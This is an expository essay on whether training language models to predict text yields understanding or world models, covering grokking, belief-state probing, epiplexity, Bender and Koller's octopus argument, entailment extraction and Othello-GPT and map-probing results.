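Partial rules fall between storing sums and doing arithmetic, and they can be very effective. Suppose a model has to predict the sum of two long numbers with random digits. If it has no idea of the answer, its loss is about 2.30 nats per digit. If it adds the two digits in the same column and ignores carrying, it narrows the answer to two possibilities, and the loss falls to about 0.69. If it also looks at the next column to the right, it can settle the carry nine times out of ten, because only a column that adds up to exactly 9 leaves any doubt, and the loss falls to about 0.07. The model could therefore get 97% of the possible improvement without a method that works for every sum.

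Branwen calls neural networks "lazy" because they learn superficial patterns first, and never get past them if the model, the data or the training is too limited. Longer training can sometimes get a model past them. In an effect called *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and then, long after its training loss has reached zero, switches to the rule behind them. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that techniques such as a penalty on large weights keep pushing the network towards simpler ways of fitting the data. Williamson mentions a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It ended up using the Fourier transform, which expresses numbers as combinations of waves.

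So the fourth premise holds in some cases but not all. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the detail a model learns depends on its capacity, on how strong the training signal is compared with the noise, and on how easily training can find a good solution. Even a solution that needs little capacity doesn't help if training can't find it. Goedecke reports Branwen's later view that current language models generalise worse than people because they haven't grokked their core domains.

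### The last gains in loss

Branwen's essay gives rough figures for a model's loss as it trains on English text. The loss starts at 8 bits per character, when the model guesses at random. It falls to about 5 once the model learns how common each letter is, and to 3 or 4 once it learns to spell. After the model has learned which words tend to occur together, the loss is below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

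After that, each improvement affects fewer characters. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that always chooses "she" correctly beats one that picks "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes that a model learns to avoid later, such as calling a character dead who was alive ten sentences earlier, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the prediction error. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because avoiding the remaining errors takes reasoning, common sense or insight into other people.

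Recall the text in which one token in 10,000 depends on difficult reasoning, such as the answer to a hard problem. If a model goes from nearly always wrong to mostly right on those tokens, raising their probability from 1% to 90%, their loss falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all tokens falls by only

(4.61 − 0.11) / 10,000 = 0.00045

According to *How scaling changes model behavior*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, small reductions in loss like this one could be disproportionately valuable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) adds some experimental support. Its forecasting method predicted language models' performance on practical tasks better than methods that used only the average loss, so the average leaves out information that matters for those tasks.

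But the same calculation shows why the training signal for deep structure is weak. If the model instead learns something trivial about punctuation that raises the probability of one token in ten from 50% to 51%, the average loss falls by 0.0020, more than four times as much as from solving the hard problems. The punctuation pattern is also easier to learn, since a million tokens of text contain 100,000 examples of it and only about 100 hard answers, each of which may need different reasoning. The detective novel is a more extreme case. Narrowing eight suspects down to two lowers the loss by 1.39 nats on a single token, which averages out to 0.000014 per token over a novel of 100,000 tokens, though following the plot would presumably help a little on other pages too.

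Branwen calls the argument "logically impeccable" but says it had long felt like a magic trick. Models might need more text than exists to pick out subtle things such as logical reasoning from the noise. They might also be too small, or use all their capacity on surface patterns and isolated facts. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen because its loss kept falling along the predicted curve and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input.

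Deep understanding can bring small gains in prediction, but so can memorisation. For example, a model could lower its average loss by 0.00045 by memorising some rarely quoted song lyrics. To find out what produced a particular gain, researchers have to look at which tokens the model predicts better.

Evidence now contradicts Branwen's suggestion that a model that predicts text better than humans must truly understand everything. The essay gives a human level of about 0.7 bits per character. The largest model in Greene's compression test scored lower, at 0.60 bits per byte, and a byte of English text is nearly always one character. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but nobody would say that this model understands everything. Branwen's claim that hard reasoning shows up only in small gains doesn't depend on the human figure, so this result doesn't undermine it.

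### Belief states inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces internal states that track hidden causes, using artificial text from hidden Markov models. These models move between hidden states and output a token with each move, according to fixed probabilities.

An ideal predictor that knows these probabilities still has to work out which state the source is in. Its *belief state* is the list of probabilities it gives to the hidden states after reading the text so far. After two heads in the coin example, the belief state is (0.988, 0.012). If η is the current belief state and the next token is *x*, the new one is

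η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state while printing *x*. The denominator is the sum of the results, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities total 1. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to a cause that can change with every token.

In the main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state with three probabilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this source the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The team trained a transformer on the tokens alone. At each position, the transformer computes 64 numbers just before its output, and the team used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the ideal belief states. Plotting those sums showed the same fractal.

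Regression can find patterns that mean little, so the team ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and a regression fitted to 20% of the data reproduced it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

The transformer had also learned things that made no immediate difference to its next prediction but could help with later ones. Suppose a source repeats the pattern "0, 1, random digit", and a reader starts at an unknown place. After "01", the reader knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the reader can't tell which of those two digits was the random one. But the digit after next is certain to be 0 after "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 after "10". A predictor that treated the two cases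 alike because they give the same next-token probabilities would do worse one token later.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that outputs two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. The source has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. The distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The belief states showed up only when the team combined the numbers from all the layers.

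This is good evidence that next-token training alone can produce a model of hidden causes. But it comes from tiny sources, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, an ideal belief state would have far more dimensions than the transformer has room for, so any real model would have to compress it, and nobody knows what would be lost. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs in the way the formula describes. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without belief states that a linear regression can find, so the task doesn't require a model to store its beliefs in this form, even though training produced it.

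### Turning a test into a better predictor

Cao and Vempala proved that bounded tests can't tell the model's text from real text. Their proof relies on a way to turn any test that could tell them apart into better predictions.

Suppose a test flags passages of *k* tokens that look wrong. If it flags the model's passages more often than real ones, by a margin of α, making flagged passages less likely can improve the model. Cao and Vempala multiply the probability of each flagged passage by e⁻ᵅ and rescale. They prove that doing this on suitably spaced passages lowers the loss by at least α²/4*k* per token. The new model has to include the test, so it is somewhat larger.

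So if a somewhat larger model couldn't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no test of limited size can have a large margin. The developer doesn't need to know the tests. They can train a model of one size, then a slightly larger one, and keep the first if the loss falls by less than ε²/4*k*, where ε is the largest margin they will accept. If they pick the starting size at random from a large enough range, training two models is enough at least 90% of the time.

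A test can check text for structure, such as whether each step of a calculation follows from the one before. If a small network can carry out that check, then a model that minimises the loss has to produce correct steps about as often as the training text does, even though the loss has no term for correctness.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a model of a given size, which gradient descent may not do. It covers recurrent networks rather than transformers, and the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the passages. Correcting a flaw that a reader could spot fairly often may also barely lower the loss. If a test flags the model's 100-token passages ten percentage points more often than real ones, correcting this is only guaranteed to lower the loss by 0.000025. Finally, the theorem is about the text the model writes, and doesn't establish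 that the model produces it by anything like the process that produced the original text.

### What a limited learner can extract

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing time, while every real learner has to make do with much less. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can find in data. They consider all programs that can compute probabilities for the data within a time limit. For each program, they add its own length in bits to the number of bits the data would take up when compressed with those probabilities. The program with the smallest total, *P*\*, divides the information in the data *X* into two parts:

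epiplexity = length of *P*\*

time-bounded entropy = average of −log₂ *P*\*(*X*)

Epiplexity is the structure the learner can use, and time-bounded entropy is everything that looks random to it. A string of scrambled digits has almost no epiplexity, because no program within the time limit does better than guessing. "010101…" also has very little, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. A large, slow drop in loss means the model has learned a lot.

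In one experiment, models saw a random starting row of cells, each 0 or 1, and had to predict the row after 48 steps. At each step, a rule set each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under one rule the models succeeded almost immediately, and under another they made no progress. Under a third, called rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly and they learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so how much there is to learn depends on what the rule produces and on the learner's limits, as well as on how simple the rule is.

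In an experiment closer to the hidden coin, a program generated a table with the probability that each of eight symbols follows each other symbol, then used it to generate 512 symbols. The models received the table with some rows missing. The program had the whole table, so it didn't need to infer anything. To reach the best possible loss, however, a model had to use the rows it was given and estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The trained models reached that loss, and their estimated epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were. They had learned a skill that the program did not contain. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about Sutskever's detective novel, since its author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards.

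This kind of inference can require a lot of computation. In a version with a rule that is hard to run backwards, hiding a few bits led models to learn more structure, but the computation they needed to succeed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

A learner with limited computation may also find structure that differs from the true process. A model that can't apply rule 54 step by step can still predict fairly well by learning about *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row, and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, and they acquired more structure as computation increased. Above a certain level of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply,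 probably because they had found the short rule itself. The team expects this reversal to be rare with natural data. No predictor of novels could simulate an author's brain cell by cell, so it would have to use concepts comparable to gliders, such as jealousy and motive.

Measurements on natural data are consistent with a weak signal. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in web text, chess games and small images. It was highest for text and lowest for images, where more than 99% of the information was random detail.

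A lower loss is a sign of more learned structure only when models are trained on the same text in the same order. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict, and the loss was higher. But the models trained on it acquired more structure, and after further training they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

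### Different worlds, same text

Even a perfect predictor needs only the distinctions that affect the text. Chedid calls a summary of the text so far *predictively sufficient* if it gives the same next-token probabilities as the full text:

*P*(next token | full text) = *P*(next token | summary)

For the hidden coin, a predictor needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails so far, not the order of the tosses. It also doesn't need to represent what is landing heads 90% of the time. A bent coin and a ten-sided die with "heads" on nine of its faces would produce any given sequence with the same probability. Predicting text can't distinguish between two worlds that give every possible text the same probability.

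In all the theories above, prediction can't distinguish between structures that produce the same text. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, and they expect a transformer to learn only the smallest set of states that can generate it. In Solomonoff's theory, two programs that always print the same text keep the same relative weights forever, so the shorter one always has the higher weight, whether or not it is the one that actually produced the text. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) makes the same point about models that predict images, where a model that works only with the pixels can't distinguish two hidden states that look identical.

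A learner can also easily miss distinctions that barely affect prediction. Chedid describes a case in which one explanation of a text assigns the next token a probability of 0.70 and another assigns it 0.69. If the first is correct, using the second raises the expected loss by only about 0.0002 nats, so a learner with limited capacity gains little by distinguishing them.

The same text can fit more than one possible world, and how serious this problem is depends on how varied the text is. Suppose a model trains only on a table of distances between European cities. A correct map fits the table, but its mirror image fits equally well, and more distances wouldn't help. A few sentences about which cities lie north or east of which others would rule out the mirror image. Language models train on text from people who travelled, measured, cooked and argued, and two worlds would have to agree on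 a very large number of things to produce the same text. So there is good reason to expect models to learn whatever regularly affected what people wrote. Whether that amounts to knowing what the words mean is a separate dispute.

Accurate prediction also doesn't show where a model keeps what it has learned, or in what form. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) points out that a predictor can be accurate even with a poor internal summary if it can get the same information elsewhere. When the system had to predict from the summary alone, its summaries became more accurate, as did simulations that ran several steps ahead. The improvement grew from 5% at one step to 80% at nine. A transformer can look back at all the text in its context whenever it predicts a token, so it doesn't have to keep a single summary. To find out what trained models represent, researchers have had to examine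 their internals, for example by looking for board positions in models trained on Othello moves and for maps in models trained on ordinary text.

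## The "stochastic parrot" objection: can form alone teach meaning?

The best-known argument that predicting text can't teach a model what words mean comes from two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces it to a long discussion on Twitter in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, accept that models pick up a good deal of grammar from text, but argue that a model that sees nothing except form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

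### Form and meaning

For Bender and Koller, *form* is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes in a file. *Meaning* is the relation between a form and something outside language. That something is usually a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker wants to convey or get done. They write the relation as

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of intents. *M* is then a collection of pairs, each matching an expression with an intent it can serve. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves a real window, but intents can also concern abstract things such as bank accounts and computer file systems. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from it.

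Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same in every use, but a listener usually needs more than that to understand the speaker. If someone says a photographer asked them to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside a coat.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
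2. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. Therefore, such a model can't learn meaning.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 2 is true of any base model trained only on text, at least on a strict reading of "form". Most of the dispute is about premise 3.

Bender and Koller use thought experiments to argue that a model can't learn meaning from form alone. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub without ever seeing one run, and then has to give a program's output. In another, a model trains on English text and an unconnected collection of photographs, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. They call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is the point, because the training data lack what the model would need to pass them.

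They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English could pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. This evidence doesn't fit the argument very well. Television shows things while people talk about them, so the Dutch children had more than form and still didn't learn. They lacked someone to talk to, which a very different kind of learner with trillions of words to learn from might not need.

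### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

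O handles small talk well, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a rope or a coconut and couldn't follow the instructions. But B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, though only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O doesn't understand the request, so the deception fails.

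When Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

O could learn to give useful advice without learning to identify the objects its words refer to. It couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and reading more messages might never change that. But advice about a weapon is text, and A can match the word "stick" to the sticks. O fails partly because A and B had presumably never discussed bears. If it had read thousands of accounts of people sharpening sticks and facing bears, it might send good advice without ever having seen a stick or a bear.

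Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly want to say new things and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system must either memorise or learn meaning. But a predictor of the hidden coin handles sequences it has never seen by keeping a count, and a network that has learned to add can do sums that weren't in its training data. Neither needs an infinite list, and it would be odd to say that either has grasped anyone's communicative intent.

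Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute the argument directly, because their training usually includes more than predicting text, such as pictures with captions, people's ratings of answers and the results of running programs. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a model with such additional data might learn some aspects of meaning. Their argument therefore applies to base models trained only on text, and much less to the assistants that companies build from them.

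Ordinary text may not be pure form either. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output the code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but said that a human developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them. It's not clear why this would be necessary, since a model that works out what the code does will better predict the expected output in the test, and next-token training therefore already rewards making the connection.

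### What the parrot paper says

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The parrot is a program that combines pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to their meaning. Readers find sense in the result, much as A does in the octopus's replies.

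Most of the paper is about other problems. Bender and colleagues ask how big is too big for a language model, and recommend that developers first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and document their training data carefully instead of "ingesting everything on the web". They also warn that huge datasets overrepresent dominant viewpoints and contain biases that could harm marginalised people. UW News, the University of Washington's news service, opened its report on the paper with racism and environmental damage. These harms don't depend on whether a model understands anything, and some could be worse with a more capable model.

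The description of models as stitching pieces together fits Shannon's word-pair method better than it fits a transformer. A good predictor has to handle sequences it has never seen, and researchers have found internal traces of game boards and maps in trained models. But someone could reject the stitching description and still hold that the words mean nothing to the models. Bender has kept to that view. *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, describes chatbots as machines for extruding synthetic text.

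### Understanding, connection to the world, and ability

People use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to make at least three claims: that language models don't understand what they write, that their words have no connection to the world, and that learning from text can't make them much more capable. Only the third implies a limit on what they can do.

Lack of understanding doesn't imply a limit on how well a system can perform. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, yet it understands nothing by Bender and Koller's definition, because it doesn't work out anyone's communicative intent.

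Lack of a connection to the world rules out some tasks. A model that receives only text can't count the dogs in a photograph, but developers can supply the missing input by adding images to the training data. The limit needn't affect tasks where both the problem and the solution are text, such as writing a proof. After OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers in October 2026, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that AI was "undeniably capable of making groundbreaking contributions", though he complained that the papers were "atrociously written". In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) takes no position on whether the AI understood its proofs, and his judgement of what AI can contribute doesn't depend on whether it did.

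Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because its use of language would eventually differ from that of someone who can connect words to the world. This prediction also assumes that some tasks are impossible without grasping what a speaker intends to communicate. Researchers can check that assumption one task at a time.

Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That position is consistent. But if every success shows only that the task didn't require meaning, then no success can count against the claim that models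 lack meaning, and the claim can't be used to predict what models will fail to do.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, replied to Bender and Koller with a proof. They agree that a model learns only from form, but argue that form carries some information about meaning because people have reasons for writing what they do. They studied *entailment*. A sentence *x* entails *y* if *y* is true in every possible world where *x* is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not the other way round. They write this as ⟦*x*⟧ ⊆ ⟦*y*⟧, where ⟦*x*⟧ is the set of possible worlds in which *x* is true.

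They start with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences the speaker believes to be true. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

Here *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text starts with *x* followed by *y*. In other words, after saying *x*, the speaker is as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*.

Suppose John has either one cat or two, with equal probability, and these are the only two sentences available. With one cat, the speaker can only say "John has a cat". With two, the speaker says each sentence half the time. The probabilities of the possible openings are:

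| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| two cats | a cat | 1/8 |
| two cats | two cats | 1/8 |
| a cat | two cats | 1/8 |
| a cat | a cat | 5/8 |

After "two cats", both continuations are equally likely, so "two cats" entails "a cat". After "a cat", they aren't equally likely, so "a cat" doesn't entail "two cats". A perfect predictor of these texts would assign the same probabilities without ever being told how many cats John has.

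Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues' main theorem is about speakers who try to be informative and brief, following the philosopher Paul Grice. The probability that such a speaker produces a text rises with the information it gives the listener and falls with the effort of saying it. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$)

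where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares the probability of adding *y* with that of stopping. If *x* entails *y*, then adding *y* after *x* gives the listener no new information, and neither does saying *y* twice. In both cases the only thing that counts is the effort of saying *y*, so the ratios match.

Using the formula on real text would take an enormous amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences with about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, which should help. But the formula also needs the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. This hardly ever happens in real text, so a model can get that probability badly wrong with almost no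 effect on its loss.

Merrill and colleagues tested the formula on an artificial language with seven expressions and three possible worlds. They generated up to 10 million texts from a simulated informative speaker and trained a trigram model, which predicts each expression from the two before it. The formula separated entailing pairs from other pairs better than chance, and did better with the trigram model's probabilities than with raw counts. This shows that even a very simple predictor's probabilities can carry some information about entailment, but the language was tiny and its speaker followed the theory perfectly.

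*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill et al., 2024) found that the probabilities that real language models assign to text do contain information about entailment. A similar test detected entailment between natural sentences well above chance, across many models and datasets, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. The paper attributes this to people writing more redundantly than the theory allows, for example when they explain something.

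These results undermine the idea that form contains no information about meaning. The 2022 paper also proves that a perfect predictor's probabilities determine any relation of meaning between sentences, as long as each difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. The proof doesn't give a method for working out the relation from those probabilities, and there may be no practical one.

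Bender and Koller could still answer that entailment relates sentences to other sentences, while meaning relates them to the world. If everyone had always used "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, "John has two cats" would still entail "John has a cat". So a model could get every entailment right and still be unable to tell which animal "cat" refers to.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged premise 1 instead, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They favour an old theory in philosophy and psychology that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to a person's other concepts. For example, someone who knows that an uncle is a parent's brother, and draws the right conclusions from this, knows most of what "uncle" means, even if they have never met one. Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models probably capture important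 aspects of meaning in this sense. They also argue that nobody can tell whether a model does so from its training data or objective, because that depends on how the model's internal states relate to each other.

This works well for words like "prime number" or "mortgage", whose use depends heavily on other words, but it is less convincing for "red" or "itchy". Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's older point that a person who knows no Chinese couldn't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. A large body of text gives a learner far more information than a dictionary, because it shows how people use words when they argue, trade and give directions. But however many relations a learner knows, they may fit more than one world, as with the mirror-image map of Europe.

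The two sides disagree partly about which relation to call "meaning". A model might know how "coconut" relates to thousands of other words but be unable to recognise a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill could say it has much of the word's meaning, and Bender and Koller could say it has none, even if they agreed on everything the model can do.

### What prediction selects for

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" confuses what shaped the model with what it does. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring survival and reproduction, but people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about reproduction, and some people, such as monks, choose to be celibate.

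Alexander applies the same reasoning to learning within a lifetime. If the theory of predictive coding is right about brains, a child learns addition partly because it lets the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still ends up doing addition. Training a model to predict tokens likewise selects whatever internal machinery predicts them well, and that machinery might do arithmetic or keep track of a tiger.

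This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a system trained to predict can't be reasoning. It doesn't show that any particular model is reasoning, because training it to predict could equally have produced a large collection of shortcuts. Alexander cites research on how one model keeps track of its position in a line of text, but findings about line breaks may not apply to how a model handles tigers.

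The argument also has little force against Bender and Koller, whose complaint is about the data. A brain that predicts its senses gets light and sound from the tiger itself, while a language model gets what people wrote about tigers. Alexander says the analogy between the two kinds of prediction is close but inexact, and leaves the differences between tokens and sense data for another essay.

### Sceptical views in 2026

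The mathematical results of 2026 have moved some of the debate from whether AI can solve hard problems to what the solutions are worth. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that a proof becomes part of mathematics only when people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. They think that separating "solving" from "understanding" produces "dead logical artifacts", and that a flood of unread proofs will use up mathematicians' limited attention. This is a serious worry about mathematics as a human activity, but it doesn't limit which problems a model could solve. In fact, part of the worry is that AI produces proofs faster than people can take them in.

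The mathematician Nestor Guillen also cares more about understanding than about settling conjectures, but is less gloomy. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), he adopts the view of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans that large models are best seen as "a new kind of cultural and social technology", which lets people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, mathematicians should take shared pride in a new mathematical idea from a language model, because it draws on their collective work. Guillen saw support for this in a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced in September 2026, because Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of two earlier mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

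Guillen's view explains where much of the ability comes from, but a model that draws on the human record could still go beyond it. Human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas and still have new ones. The record might eventually run out of ideas that a model can usefully combine or extend, but we can't tell from Buckmaster's acknowledgement whether that point is near.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a position between the view that AI is a parrot and the view that it has a human-like mind. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which, like AI, can't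 explain their own thinking.

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, also comes up in the interview. He tapped out answers with a hoof, but he was responding to small, unintentional movements by the questioner. Investigators discovered this when they used questioners who didn't know the answers and Hans failed. Bender and Koller describe a similar case with BERT, a 2018 language model. It did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered copies of the questions that made certain giveaway words useless.

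Tests like these can reveal that a model is using a shortcut, even without agreement on what "understanding" means. But passing one rules out only the shortcut the researchers thought to remove, and a model trained on most of the internet could have learned many others.

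## What has been found inside trained predictors

Experiments can help determine whether a predictor tracks the world behind its text or relies on shortcuts. Researchers have mostly used small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, because they know the true state of these worlds at every moment and can compare it with what the network has learned.

### What would count as a world model

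People use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that a model needn't capture every detail. A weather model, for example, leaves out most details of the atmosphere.

For a text predictor, a good case would need three kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can read the state of the world from the network's internal activity.
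- When they alter that activity, the predictions change to fit the altered state.
- The tracking still works in situations unlike those in the training text.

Most studies start by using a probe to read information from inside the network. Researchers run many texts through the network, record the numbers inside it, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some fact from those numbers. Then they test it on new texts. A *linear* probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

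A successful probe is weak evidence by itself that a network models the world. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so a probe can partly succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. For example, a list of chess moves determines the position on the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from a network that only copied the list. And the information a probe finds may have no effect on the network's predictions.

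### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

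The transformer received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising can't explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

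A nonlinear probe could read the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26%, still much better than the 47% from always guessing "empty".

Next, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. So the network used its internal board to predict moves, even in positions that could not have appeared in training.

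Linear probes had done badly, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the probes looked for black and white discs, while the network represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense because, in those terms, the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. A probe for colour would have to swap its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. With "mine" and "yours" as the labels, a linear probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white.

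This also made the board much easier to edit. Adding a single direction to the network's internal numbers could flip a disc (0.10 errors on average) or erase one (0.02). Negative results call for caution too, because a probe can fail when researchers look for the right information in the wrong form.

But the board didn't explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the moves. Editing the board still changed the late-game predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors per position. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts that bypass it.

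In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello task with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

### Places, dates and line breaks

Othello has simple rules and a small board, whereas ordinary language models learn from text on many subjects. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether such models contain a literal map. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude.

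With the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in position among places it hadn't seen. Probes for dates accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, books and films came out. The probe for places in New York City accounted for only 36% of the variation in position, presumably because most of the places in that dataset are obscure.

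Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that their map could appear even if the model represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn the position of each country from its training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map of the world, but the countries' positions would be stored in the probe rather than the model.

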